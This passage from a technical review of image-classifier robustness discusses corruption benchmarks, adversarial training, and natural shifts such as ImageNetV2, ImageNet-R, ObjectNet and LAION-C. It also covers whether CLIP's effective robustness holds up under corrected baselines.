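Training on a strong shift doesn't always protect against milder ones either. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits did well at the noise levels in between, but networks trained on upright digits and digits turned by a large angle sometimes did worse on slightly turned digits than networks trained only on upright ones. One plausible reason is that heavy noise hides everything light noise hides, whereas a digit turned by 80 degrees has its strokes in different places from one turned by 10. Results were mixed for photographs altered to look as if taken in low light. Training on moderately dark images helped with milder darkness, but training on very dark ones lowered accuracy under mild darkness and even on the original images.

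Large-scale pretraining didn't remove the problem in these 2023 experiments. With a new final layer, CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, recognised clean digits as well as a network trained from scratch. At the mildest noise level, however, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 fell more than 40 points behind the network trained from scratch. But under strong rotation, pretrained models did much better than those trained from scratch. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that the pretraining images contained many rotated objects but little Gaussian noise.

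### Adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image chosen to make a model make a mistake. The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes such altered images in the training data. Each defence assumes a limit on the changes. The most common limit caps the change to any single pixel, and another caps the overall size of the change. Both limits use ℓp norms, a family of mathematical measures of size. Other perturbations shift colours, bend the image slightly, or stay within a limit on how different the image looks.

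*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models on perturbation types that their training had not covered. Robustness under one ℓp limit predicted robustness under a larger limit or a different norm fairly well, with R² above 0.7 in every setting. It also predicted robustness to recolouring. But for CIFAR-10 models trained with the per-pixel limit, R² was close to zero for spatial distortions and for one of the two perturbation types limited by appearance.

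Model rankings can change greatly when the test uses unfamiliar perturbations. The top CIFAR-10 model resisted 71% of the familiar perturbations and 36% of the unfamiliar ones. A model from 2020 resisted 54% and 46%, and rose from 70th place to third when unfamiliar perturbations and changed data replaced the familiar test. Training on perturbations limited by how much they change an image's appearance had a similar effect. One model trained this way scored 29% on the familiar per-pixel type, while a model with standard adversarial training scored 49%. On the types outside the ℓp family, the first model scored 48% and the standard one 19%. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because two of the four types in that group use the kind of limit the first model trained on.

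Adversarial robustness only partly carries over to changed data. On CIFAR-10, the average model lost 18 points of robustness across the corruptions and naturally shifted datasets, and about 30 under fog or changed contrast. Robustness on the original data predicted robustness on the changed data with R² above 0.9 for most shifts. As with ordinary accuracy, these fits are little help in comparing models that are equally robust on the original data, and exceptions can be severe. One method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9.

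A model can be robust to image corruptions and have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. Two leading methods from a corruption leaderboard kept more than 80% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but resisted at most 1% of adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already broken still made a model's predictions about 40% less likely to flip under small, ordinary changes such as slight blur or tilting.

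### What makes two corruptions agree

In the two-cue model, if networks differ only in how they weight the cues, their rankings tend to be the same under two corruptions that disturb the same cue and opposite under two that disturb different cues. Even when the cue is the same, the order can change with the strength of the corruption, because the best weight depends on how noisy the cue is. With v_c at 1, a network that puts a weight of 0.1 on detail beats one that puts 0.2 on it when v_d is 9, but loses to it when v_d is 4. Networks can also differ in how well they read both cues, which makes the two rankings more similar. The correlation in a real collection depends on whether the networks differ more in this ability or in their weights. That may be why agreement is high among models of very different quality and weak among networks trained from different seeds, whose differences are small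 and scattered over many cues.

A corruption's family doesn't reliably predict which cues it disturbs. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 24 points under glass blur but lowered it by 4 under motion blur. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels at random, behaves more like a noise. Matching frequencies isn't enough either, as fog noise showed. The distance measure that Mintun and colleagues propose does better because it compares how two transformations affect a trained network, but it can miss similarities. It placed one of the new noises far from impulse noise even though the two are conceptually similar, and they suspect this is because one adds dark specks and the other bright ones.

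## Do corruption tests predict performance on real-world image shifts?

Corruption tests take much less work to make than tests of natural shifts because they reuse photographs that already have labels. Researchers therefore often treat corruption scores as a stand-in for performance on real-world shifts. But a real-world shift may alter visual cues that no corruption in the test affects.

### 204 models in 213 settings

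In 2020, Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to synthetic image shifts predicts robustness to real-world ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet, which adds up to only 194. Their synthetic tests were image corruptions, a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles, and adversarial attacks.

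Seven tests used natural shifts. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet contain new photographs, and two more tests contain single frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Another two use the same videos to test consistency. They count a frame as correct only if the model also correctly classifies up to 20 nearly identical neighbouring frames. The last test, ImageNet-A, contains photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified.

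Taori and colleagues excluded the standard models and correlated the remaining models' effective robustness on synthetic tests with their effective robustness on natural ones. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with the average over corruptions and −0.05 with the average over adversarial attacks. If the roughly 120 models were independent, the 95% interval around 0.24 would run from 0.06 to 0.40. The real uncertainty is larger because many are variants of the same ResNet-50.

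The correlation is low partly because models hardly differ in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the highest value Taori and colleagues highlight is 2.1 points, and each score can be off by up to half a point because the test has only 10,000 images. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix averages 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNetV2, their effective robustness is −0.1 and −0.8 points, respectively. Other ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection range from −0.6 to 0.3, so a gain of almost 17 points on corrupted images came with a change on ImageNetV2 no larger than the differences between ordinary networks.

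### Individual corruptions

An average over many corruptions could hide a few that predict natural shifts well. Taori and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each synthetic test separately. This table shows some of the correlations in effective robustness. (The averages differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two versions.)

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames | Consistency across frames | ImageNet-A |
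|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

The video columns show results for ImageNet-Vid-Robust. No synthetic test predicted performance on all the natural shifts. The brightness test was the best predictor for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but a poor one for consistency, and no synthetic test predicted performance on ImageNet-A.

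The highest correlations in such a table may be unreliable. With more than 40 synthetic tests and seven natural ones, a few correlations will look high by luck. The correlations also depend on how the corrupted images are made. Taori and colleagues ran most corruptions twice, once with their own software and once with the published ImageNet-C images, which are JPEG files. The table uses the published images. With their own software, the correlation between Gaussian blur and ObjectNet was −0.07 instead of 0.40, and the one between brightness and ObjectNet was 0.11 instead of 0.48.

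Scores on a synthetic test can predict performance on a natural shift even if training on the synthetic corruption does little to improve robustness to that shift. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, compared with −0.4 for an ordinary ResNet-50 from the same source.

The correlation of 0.84 between attacks and consistency has a similar problem. It comes from adversarially trained networks, whose predictions change little between neighbouring frames but which are less accurate even before the shift. Their effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust averaged 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 variants among them averaged −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training lowered their accuracy under the shift. The same networks probably explain the negative correlation for fog, since adversarial training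 makes networks less robust to corruptions that disturb coarse patterns.

Corruption training did help on one natural test, the video frames of YTBB-Robust, where training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised accuracy by 6.3 points and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. Taori and colleagues do not settle why. Video frames often contain compression artefacts and motion blur, so this shift may resemble the corruptions more than ImageNetV2 does. Accuracy did not improve consistently on the other natural tests.

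### Paintings, blur, shops and clothes

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. They were responding to an early version of the work by Taori and colleagues, which covered only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They objected that existing natural tests change several things at once, such as the time, place and camera, without recording which. They built four new datasets to separate some of these changes:

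- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet instructions had told annotators to exclude such images.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes.
- StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops in 20 business categories. The training images come from North America in 2019, and each test set changes the year, the camera or the country.
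- DeepFashion Remixed has pictures of clothing, and its test sets change the size of the item, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 and introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a second network that outputs images, while randomly distorting that network's weights and activations. The resulting image still shows the same object, but with distortions that ordinary blurs and rotations don't produce.

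The table shows error rates in percent, except that the ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error and the clothing column gives average precision over eight shifts, where higher is better. The shops and clothing results come from new networks trained on those datasets with the same methods.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in France | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
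| Ordinary | 76.7 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – | – |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 65.8 | 54.8 | 62.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 71.6 | 68.6 | – | – |

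The results for blur are the best evidence that a synthetic test can predict a natural one. Ten networks rank in nearly the same order by average error on the four ImageNet-C blurs as by error on real blurry photographs, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.94. The gains from data augmentation were smaller on the real photographs, though. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. With only 1,000 real photographs, a difference of a few tenths of a point, such as that between AugMix and DeepAugment, is too small to be meaningful.

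On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, the same combination cut error by almost 11 points, even though the augmentation wasn't designed with paintings in mind. The augmented network's error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was 8.0%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary network, so greater overall accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

A corruption score is an unreliable guide to performance on ImageNet-R. The network trained with AugMix and the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger image collection, have almost the same mean corruption error and almost the same error on ordinary images of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. But the AugMix network's error rate on renditions is about four percentage points lower.

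On the shop pictures, the methods' ranking on ImageNet-C did not predict their ranking in France. Across the five methods tested on both, the Spearman correlation between mean corruption error and error on French shop pictures is zero, though five methods are far too few to estimate it well. DeepAugment lowered accuracy on both ordinary and French shop pictures. Changing the year or the camera had little effect on any of the networks, so the methods had little lost accuracy to recover.

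On the clothing images, gains under shift mostly tracked gains on ordinary test images. AugMix, for example, raised average precision by 2.8 points on ordinary images and by 2.2 under shift. Imitating the shift in training did not always give the best result. Random erasure, which blanks out rectangles in training images, raised performance on heavily obscured clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer raised it to 43.2.

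### How both findings can hold

Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their collection. They confirmed that augmentation could help on ImageNet-R, and found a larger effect for one adversarially trained network with feature denoising (layers that smooth the network's internal signals). The ranges in this table cover the two networks of each type in their collection.

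| Type of network | Effective robustness on ImageNet-R | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 11.2 points (best) | −0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 22.7 points (best) | −0.1 to 0.4 points |

So methods that seemed not to help on ImageNetV2 made a large difference on renditions. The denoising network also had a relative robustness of 5.7 points on ImageNet-R, so it was more accurate there and didn't just lose less accuracy from a low starting point. The adversarially trained network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested lost less accuracy than the ordinary network between ordinary images and renditions, but it did worse on both. Its error on ordinary images of the 200 classes was 25.1%, against 7.9% for the ordinary network.

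Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the pattern to texture. Ordinary networks rely heavily on surface texture, which is different in a painting or a blurred image. Diverse augmentation also distorts texture, so it trains the network to use other information. A replication such as ImageNetV2 has much the same textures as the training data, so relying less on texture helps little there.

The invented network that combines a detail cue with a coarse cue shows why such training might have no effect on a replicated dataset. Suppose the new photographs are harder in every respect, so that the noise variance of both cues grows by the same factor k. Then

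$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

whatever weight the network puts on detail. All networks lie on the same line, and changing the weights can only move a network along it. If k is 2, the network with equal weights falls from 92% to 84%, and the one trained with noisy detail falls from 87% to 78%. In the earlier example, where the shift disturbed only the detail cue, the second network instead beat the first by 11 points. The same training therefore gives no effective robustness on one shift and a great deal on the other.

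Texture can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered mean corruption error by 11 points but error on renditions by only 1. If pretraining had mainly made the network less dependent on texture, it should have helped more with renditions. Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only weakly correlated with average robustness to corruptions or attacks across their wider collection of models. A few methods improve robustness to both corruptions and renditions, but a high score on corruption tests isn't enough to identify them.

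Hendrycks and colleagues call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given their own findings on shops and clothes. Taori and colleagues claim more narrowly that averaging over many corruptions doesn't give a comprehensive measure of robustness, and the ImageNet-R results are compatible with that. A clinic that expects blurry retina photographs has good reason to run a blur test, but the test may be of very little use for predicting how a model will perform on patients from another country.

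### Choosing a better set of tests

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) studied how much information robustness tests add beyond ordinary accuracy. They evaluated 39 models from 12 groups on 23 robustness measures, all of which ranked the models similarly. They then trained a simple classifier to guess a model's group from its scores. Most measures improved the guesses only slightly when added to ImageNet accuracy. Measures that reuse ImageNet pictures, such as ImageNet-C, added less than those with other pictures. The best pair to add was ObjectNet and a video test.

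They then subtracted the part of each score that ImageNet accuracy predicted and looked for patterns in the remainder. Only one dimension of variation was larger than expected by chance. This suggests that the measures share something beyond accuracy, which seems to conflict with the weak correlations in the larger collection.

These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Djolonga and colleagues fitted a straight line in ImageNet accuracy to each measure, which can create correlations between the measures if the true trends are curved. Correlations could also arise because some of the measures use the same videos. Their collection included several models trained on much more data, which may do better on many tests at once, but few trained specifically to resist corruptions. With 39 models, a second dimension of robustness would have to be fairly strong to be distinguishable from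 chance.

In the same paper, testing models on higher-resolution images often raised accuracy substantially on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but rarely helped on ImageNet-C, the corruption test. ImageNet-C images come already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so enlarging them adds no information. A developer who tuned the resolution on ImageNet-C would usually have kept the original setting and missed the gains on the other two datasets.

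Djolonga and colleagues built a different kind of synthetic test, SI-SCORE, which pastes objects onto backgrounds and varies their size, position and rotation. These changes resemble those in ObjectNet more than blur or noise do. Models generally became less sensitive to all three as they and their training sets grew. But of two ResNet-50s that normalise their internal signals differently, one was better on small objects and the other on large ones.

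Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to find out which corruptions a benchmark should contain. Their method uses a score for how much two corruptions overlap. Let R be a network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, with a subscript for the corruption and a superscript for the network. Network 1 trains on corruption 1, network 2 trains on corruption 2, and network 0 trains only on clean images. The overlap is

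$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{1}-R_2^{0}}{R_2^{2}-R_2^{0}} + \frac{R_1^{2}-R_1^{0}}{R_1^{1}-R_1^{0}}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose a network trained only on clean images keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise and 50% under blur. Training on noise raises these to 80% and 60%, and training on blur raises them to 50% and 90%. For each corruption, training on the other one adds 10 points, a quarter of the 40 points that direct training adds, so the overlap is 0.25.

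The same three researchers had argued in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) that a benchmark should avoid corruptions whose robustness scores are too closely correlated. Otherwise, robustness to several similar kinds of noise would count as separate successes. People who test adversarial defences already apply the same principle when choosing attacks.

For the new study, they grouped 40 corruptions into six categories by overlap. Five categories roughly covered spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth was a mixture. They checked the grouping on 21 networks, where the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

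They then generated thousands of benchmarks and measured how well each predicted the accuracy drop on five natural tests. Benchmarks of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural tests when they covered two categories and 0.72 when they covered all six categories. Increasing the number of corruptions from six to 18, still with equal numbers from each category, raised the correlation to 0.75. Unequal numbers lowered it. They also tested two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, and the better one averaged 0.70.

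The improvement was largest on renditions and sketches. On ImageNet-R, the 18-corruption benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.71, while neither existing benchmark exceeded 0.57. On ImageNetV2, both existing benchmarks did better, at 0.86 and 0.92 compared with 0.79 for the new ones. Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

All of these values are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, mainly because the two groups measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the drop in accuracy without removing the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. They considered their networks similar enough for this, but the networks ranged from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, which score about 70% and 78% on ImageNet in Taori and colleagues' tests. Differences in ordinary accuracy could therefore produce much of the agreement. They might also explain the odd result on ImageNetV2,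 where ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, because a benchmark that mostly reflects ordinary accuracy would predict the drop there very well.

Covering more kinds of corruption is sensible even if it doesn't improve prediction, since a developer who can't anticipate the shift has no reason to count noise three times. The evidence that it does improve prediction comes from 21 networks, and the differences in correlation are modest. It doesn't show that the new benchmarks would help developers choose better among equally accurate models.

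### Models that have already seen the corruptions

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a curated collection in which noisy or heavily compressed pictures are rare, but many later models were trained on huge collections of web images, where such pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, one such public collection, and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C because it was trained on similar images, so a good score is weak evidence that it could handle a corruption absent from its training data.

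They built a replacement from six distortions too strange to be common online:

- a mosaic of smaller pictures
- glitches that displace strips of the image and shift its colours
- bent vertical lines that replace the image's detail
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers made from patches of other images
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares

Each distortion has five intensities. The test uses 16 broad categories, such as bird and boat, and contains about 131,000 images.

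The LAION-C paper supports its claim that the benchmark's images are novel with a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, computed from the features that a trained network extracts. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION's images, and ImageNet-C was about 40. The paper also compares the scores of 58 models, which had levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories but still varied widely on LAION-C.

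Li, Klein and colleagues report that the scores of nine models pretrained on a larger LAION collection had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common robustness tests. If the 27-point figure pools all five intensities, part of the spread comes from the test's design, because they chose the intensities so that accuracy would range from almost perfect to chance. Either way, ImageNet-C is a poor basis for choosing between these models because scores on it level off.

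The distortions in a hard test might have destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the same distortions. The "before" column also shows how much one strong model's performance can vary across distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
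| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the images were therefore still recognisable. In laboratory tests with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best participant on most distortions and did far better on stickers, shapes and squares. People did better than the models at the strongest level of vertical lines.

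LAION-C fixes one weakness of older corruption tests, whose distortions are too common in the images used to train models on web data. But it may not predict performance on natural shifts any better. Changing the camera or country doesn't turn photographs into mosaics, so a wide spread of scores on mosaics could reflect abilities that matter little elsewhere. ImageNet-C may remain more relevant for a developer who expects ordinary blur, because a model that learned to handle blur from web images can still handle it in use.

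## Does robustness to one real-world image shift extend to others?

A developer who distrusts corruption tests can use unaltered images instead. Each natural test still changes only some things, though, and the main ones change very different things:

| Test | What changes |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | The photographs are new, but the collection procedure is the original one |
| ObjectNet | Familiar objects appear in varied settings and positions |
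| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, single frames | Video frames replace photographs |
| The same videos, consistency | The model must also be right on up to 20 nearly identical neighbouring frames |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings replace photographs |
| Terra Incognita and iWildCam | Wildlife cameras stand in new places |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides come from a new hospital |

The consistency tests also use a different baseline. Their standard score is accuracy on single video frames, while the other ImageNet tests use accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network that recognises few frames can therefore have high effective robustness, as long as its few right answers stay right from one frame to the next.

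### Adversarial training and extra data

This difference matters for adversarially trained networks, which had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on consistency in ImageNet-Vid-Robust but were less accurate there than ordinary networks. In their 2020 collection of ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found a smaller gain of 4.9 points in YTBB-Robust, and most of these networks had an effective robustness within about half a point of zero on ImageNetV2. The gain in YTBB-Robust didn't usually bring higher accuracy either. The adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness there, but their accuracy across frames averaged 0.7 points lower than without adversarial training.

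Training on more data was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but it did not help every model. The table shows effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in percentage points.

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.54 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | 1.11 |
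| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |
| BiT, five versions | The full ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | −1.35 to −0.31 |

Even the gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 that the trend predicted. The two models trained on Google's images also differ in size and method (EfficientNet-L2 learned partly from an earlier model's labels), so the data alone can't explain why only one of them gained.

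Some of these models did well on several shifts. EfficientNet-L2 and the Instagram models were far above the trend on renditions and sketches, with effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. EfficientNet-L2 also gained 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two consistency tests, making it the closest to a generally robust model in the collection. Other models gained on only one shift. Those trained on 100 million YFCC images were 0.3 to 1.2 points above the trend on ImageNetV2, but several were at or below it on ImageNet-R.

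The billion Instagram images may include many paintings and cartoons, in which case the renditions in ImageNet-R are hardly a shift for a model trained on that collection. Taori and colleagues asked the people who built the collection how common such images were, but had not received an answer when they published.

Taori and colleagues found that varying the amount of ImageNet training data changed networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness. They trained networks on random subsets with as few as one thirty-second of the images, and on subsets with as few as 125 classes. They suggest that the diversity or quality of labels might matter more than the number of images, or that extra data helps only once ordinary accuracy is close to its limit.

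### Which natural tests agree?

The correlations Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural tests also suggest that the natural tests fall into pairs. Effective robustness to speckle noise, for example, correlates at 0.74 and 0.66 with the two consistency tests, at 0.42 and 0.36 with the two single-frame tests, and at 0.08 and −0.02 with ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Most other synthetic tests show a similar grouping. DeepAugment fits it too, since it gave effective robustness on both single-frame tests and none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

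The correlations also put a limit on agreement between pairs. A partial correlation can't exceed 1, so if natural tests X and Y each have a known correlation with a synthetic test S, then

$$r_{XY} \le r_{XS}\,r_{YS} + \sqrt{(1-r_{XS}^2)(1-r_{YS}^2)}.$$

Average robustness to adversarial attacks correlates at 0.84 with consistency on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and at −0.19 with ObjectNet. If both figures cover the same models, the correlation between those two natural tests is at most 0.37. So a developer who chose a network for its consistency across video frames would learn little about how well it handles objects in unusual positions. The two consistency tests correlate with robustness to the attacks at 0.84 and 0.70, so under the same assumption, their correlation with each other is at least 0.20.

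None of these tests measures robustness to a change of country. Taori and colleagues would like to add the Inclusive Images dataset, which has a more balanced share of pictures from Africa, Asia and South America. Results on the shop pictures from Hendrycks and colleagues are a reason to test this shift separately, because a new country affected the networks but a new year or camera barely did.

### CLIP and its relatives

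In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP seemed to improve greatly on these small and uneven gains. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images. It can classify pictures *zero-shot*, without training on ImageNet, by finding the class name that best matches the picture. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compared CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC, with more conventional classifiers. It measured the share of ImageNet accuracy each model kept under a shift, averaged over several natural and several artificial shifts.

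| Model | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Kept, natural shifts | Kept, artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 6.6 billion | 85.7% | 97% | – |
| ALIGN | 1.8 billion | 76.4% | 98% | – |
| CLIP (ViT-L-14) | 400 million | 75.5% | 94% | 68% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million | 88.3% | 81% | 82% |
| ResNet-34 | 300 million or fewer | 73.3% | 42% | 47% |

CLIP and ResNet-34 have similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP keeps more than twice as much of it under natural shifts. CLIP keeps 94% of its 75.5% ImageNet accuracy under these shifts, while EfficientNet-L2 keeps 81% of its 88.3%, so both end up at about 71%. Under artificial shifts, EfficientNet-L2 is well ahead, so CLIP's robustness didn't extend to every kind of shift. The results for natural shifts are averages, so they can't show how much CLIP's robustness varied among those shifts.

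According to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, robust models have four things in common: training on captions, at least 400 million images, a large network and long training. To count as robust, a model had to reach a high ImageNet accuracy and keep 90% of it. Only three models did, and all three had all four properties, so the comparison can't show which property matters.

According to Shi and colleagues, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that CLIP's robustness came from its pretraining data, and Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that effective robustness differed between pretraining datasets. Shi and colleagues also trained networks by CLIP's method on ImageNet itself, with captions such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. These networks and ordinary ImageNet classifiers followed the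 same tight linear trend on ImageNetV2. Learning from captions therefore seems to add little robustness to that shift if the training images stay the same.

### How the baseline can mislead

In 2023, Shi and colleagues argued that much of CLIP's apparent effective robustness came from measuring it against ImageNet accuracy. An invented example with two training sets, A and B, shows how this can happen.

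| Model | Accuracy on test A | Accuracy on test B | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, trained on A | 80% | 60% | 62% |
| Weak, trained on A | 60% | 36% | 38% |
| Strong, trained on B | 60% | 80% | 62% |
| Weak, trained on B | 36% | 60% | 38% |

The two strong models are equally accurate under shift, and the table is symmetrical between A and B, but each model's apparent robustness depends on which test is the baseline. On test A, the strong B model and the weak A model both score 60%. The strong B model scores 24 points higher under shift, so with test A as the baseline, it appears to have 24 points of effective robustness. With test B as the baseline, the strong A model appears to have the same advantage over models trained on B.

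Shi and colleagues fit a plane to both scores instead. For a model with accuracies x and y on the two tests, it predicts a shifted accuracy of

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\bigl(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\bigr).$$

With both weights at 0.5 and b at −0.4, this formula gives the shifted accuracies of all four models in the table, so each has an effective robustness of zero.

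Shi and colleagues applied the method to CLIP models they trained on 15 million images from either YFCC or LAION, the public web collection. The table shows average effective robustness in percentage points.

| Test | LAION models, ImageNet baseline | LAION models, both baselines | YFCC models, ImageNet baseline | YFCC models, both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
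| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy (on the logit scale), while the two accuracies together explained 98%. The correction also worked fairly well on models not used in the fit. For downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5.

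Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no higher effective robustness than ordinary classifiers. CLIP's training data can still bring a benefit. Suppose that training set B contains many drawings, and that accuracy on a test of sketches depends only on accuracy on test B, with w_x at 0, w_y at 1 and b still at −0.4. The strong B model then scores 73% on sketches and the strong A model 50%. Both have an effective robustness of zero by the new measure, but the B model is better at recognising sketches. The two findings are compatible because the new measure removes the advantage that comes from the training data, which is the advantage that *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* was about.

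The method could also overcorrect. The gap between a model's two accuracies is nearly enough to identify which data it was trained on, so a plane fitted to both groups could hide a real difference in robustness between them. The method also needs a test set from each training distribution. Shi and colleagues made these for YFCC and LAION by automatically matching captions to class names, but they couldn't do this for models with private training data, which include OpenAI's original CLIP and any newer model whose developer hasn't released the data.

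### Agreement after the correction

Models in a group can differ even when the group's average is near zero. After the correction, models trained only on ImageNet still had a standard deviation of about 4 points on ObjectNet. If robustness were general, the models that scored above the prediction on ObjectNet would also score above it on the other three tests.

Shi and colleagues don't report these correlations, but they give the standard deviation of effective robustness on each test and of the average over all four. From these, the variance formula used earlier for the HANS sentence types gives an approximate typical correlation between tests, with more weight on the tests where effective robustness varies more.

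| Models | ImageNet baseline | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 56 trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 54 trained on mixtures of ImageNet and YFCC | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 37 trained on ImageNet only (LAION comparison) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 36 trained on ImageNet only (YFCC comparison) | 0.0 | 0.3 |

With the ImageNet baseline, models trained on mixtures appear to have a general robustness that carries over between all four shifts. This is probably because the mixtures contain different proportions of web images, and a larger proportion raises effective robustness on every test. Controlling for accuracy on web images removes the agreement between shifts entirely for LAION, but much of it remains for YFCC. The remaining agreement could reflect a real shared trait, but the automatic labels also make the YFCC test a noisy control, which removes too little of the agreement.

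The models trained only on ImageNet better represent the options of a developer with one dataset, though their ordinary accuracy varies a lot. Among these models, agreement between natural shifts ranges from zero to about 0.4, depending on the baseline.

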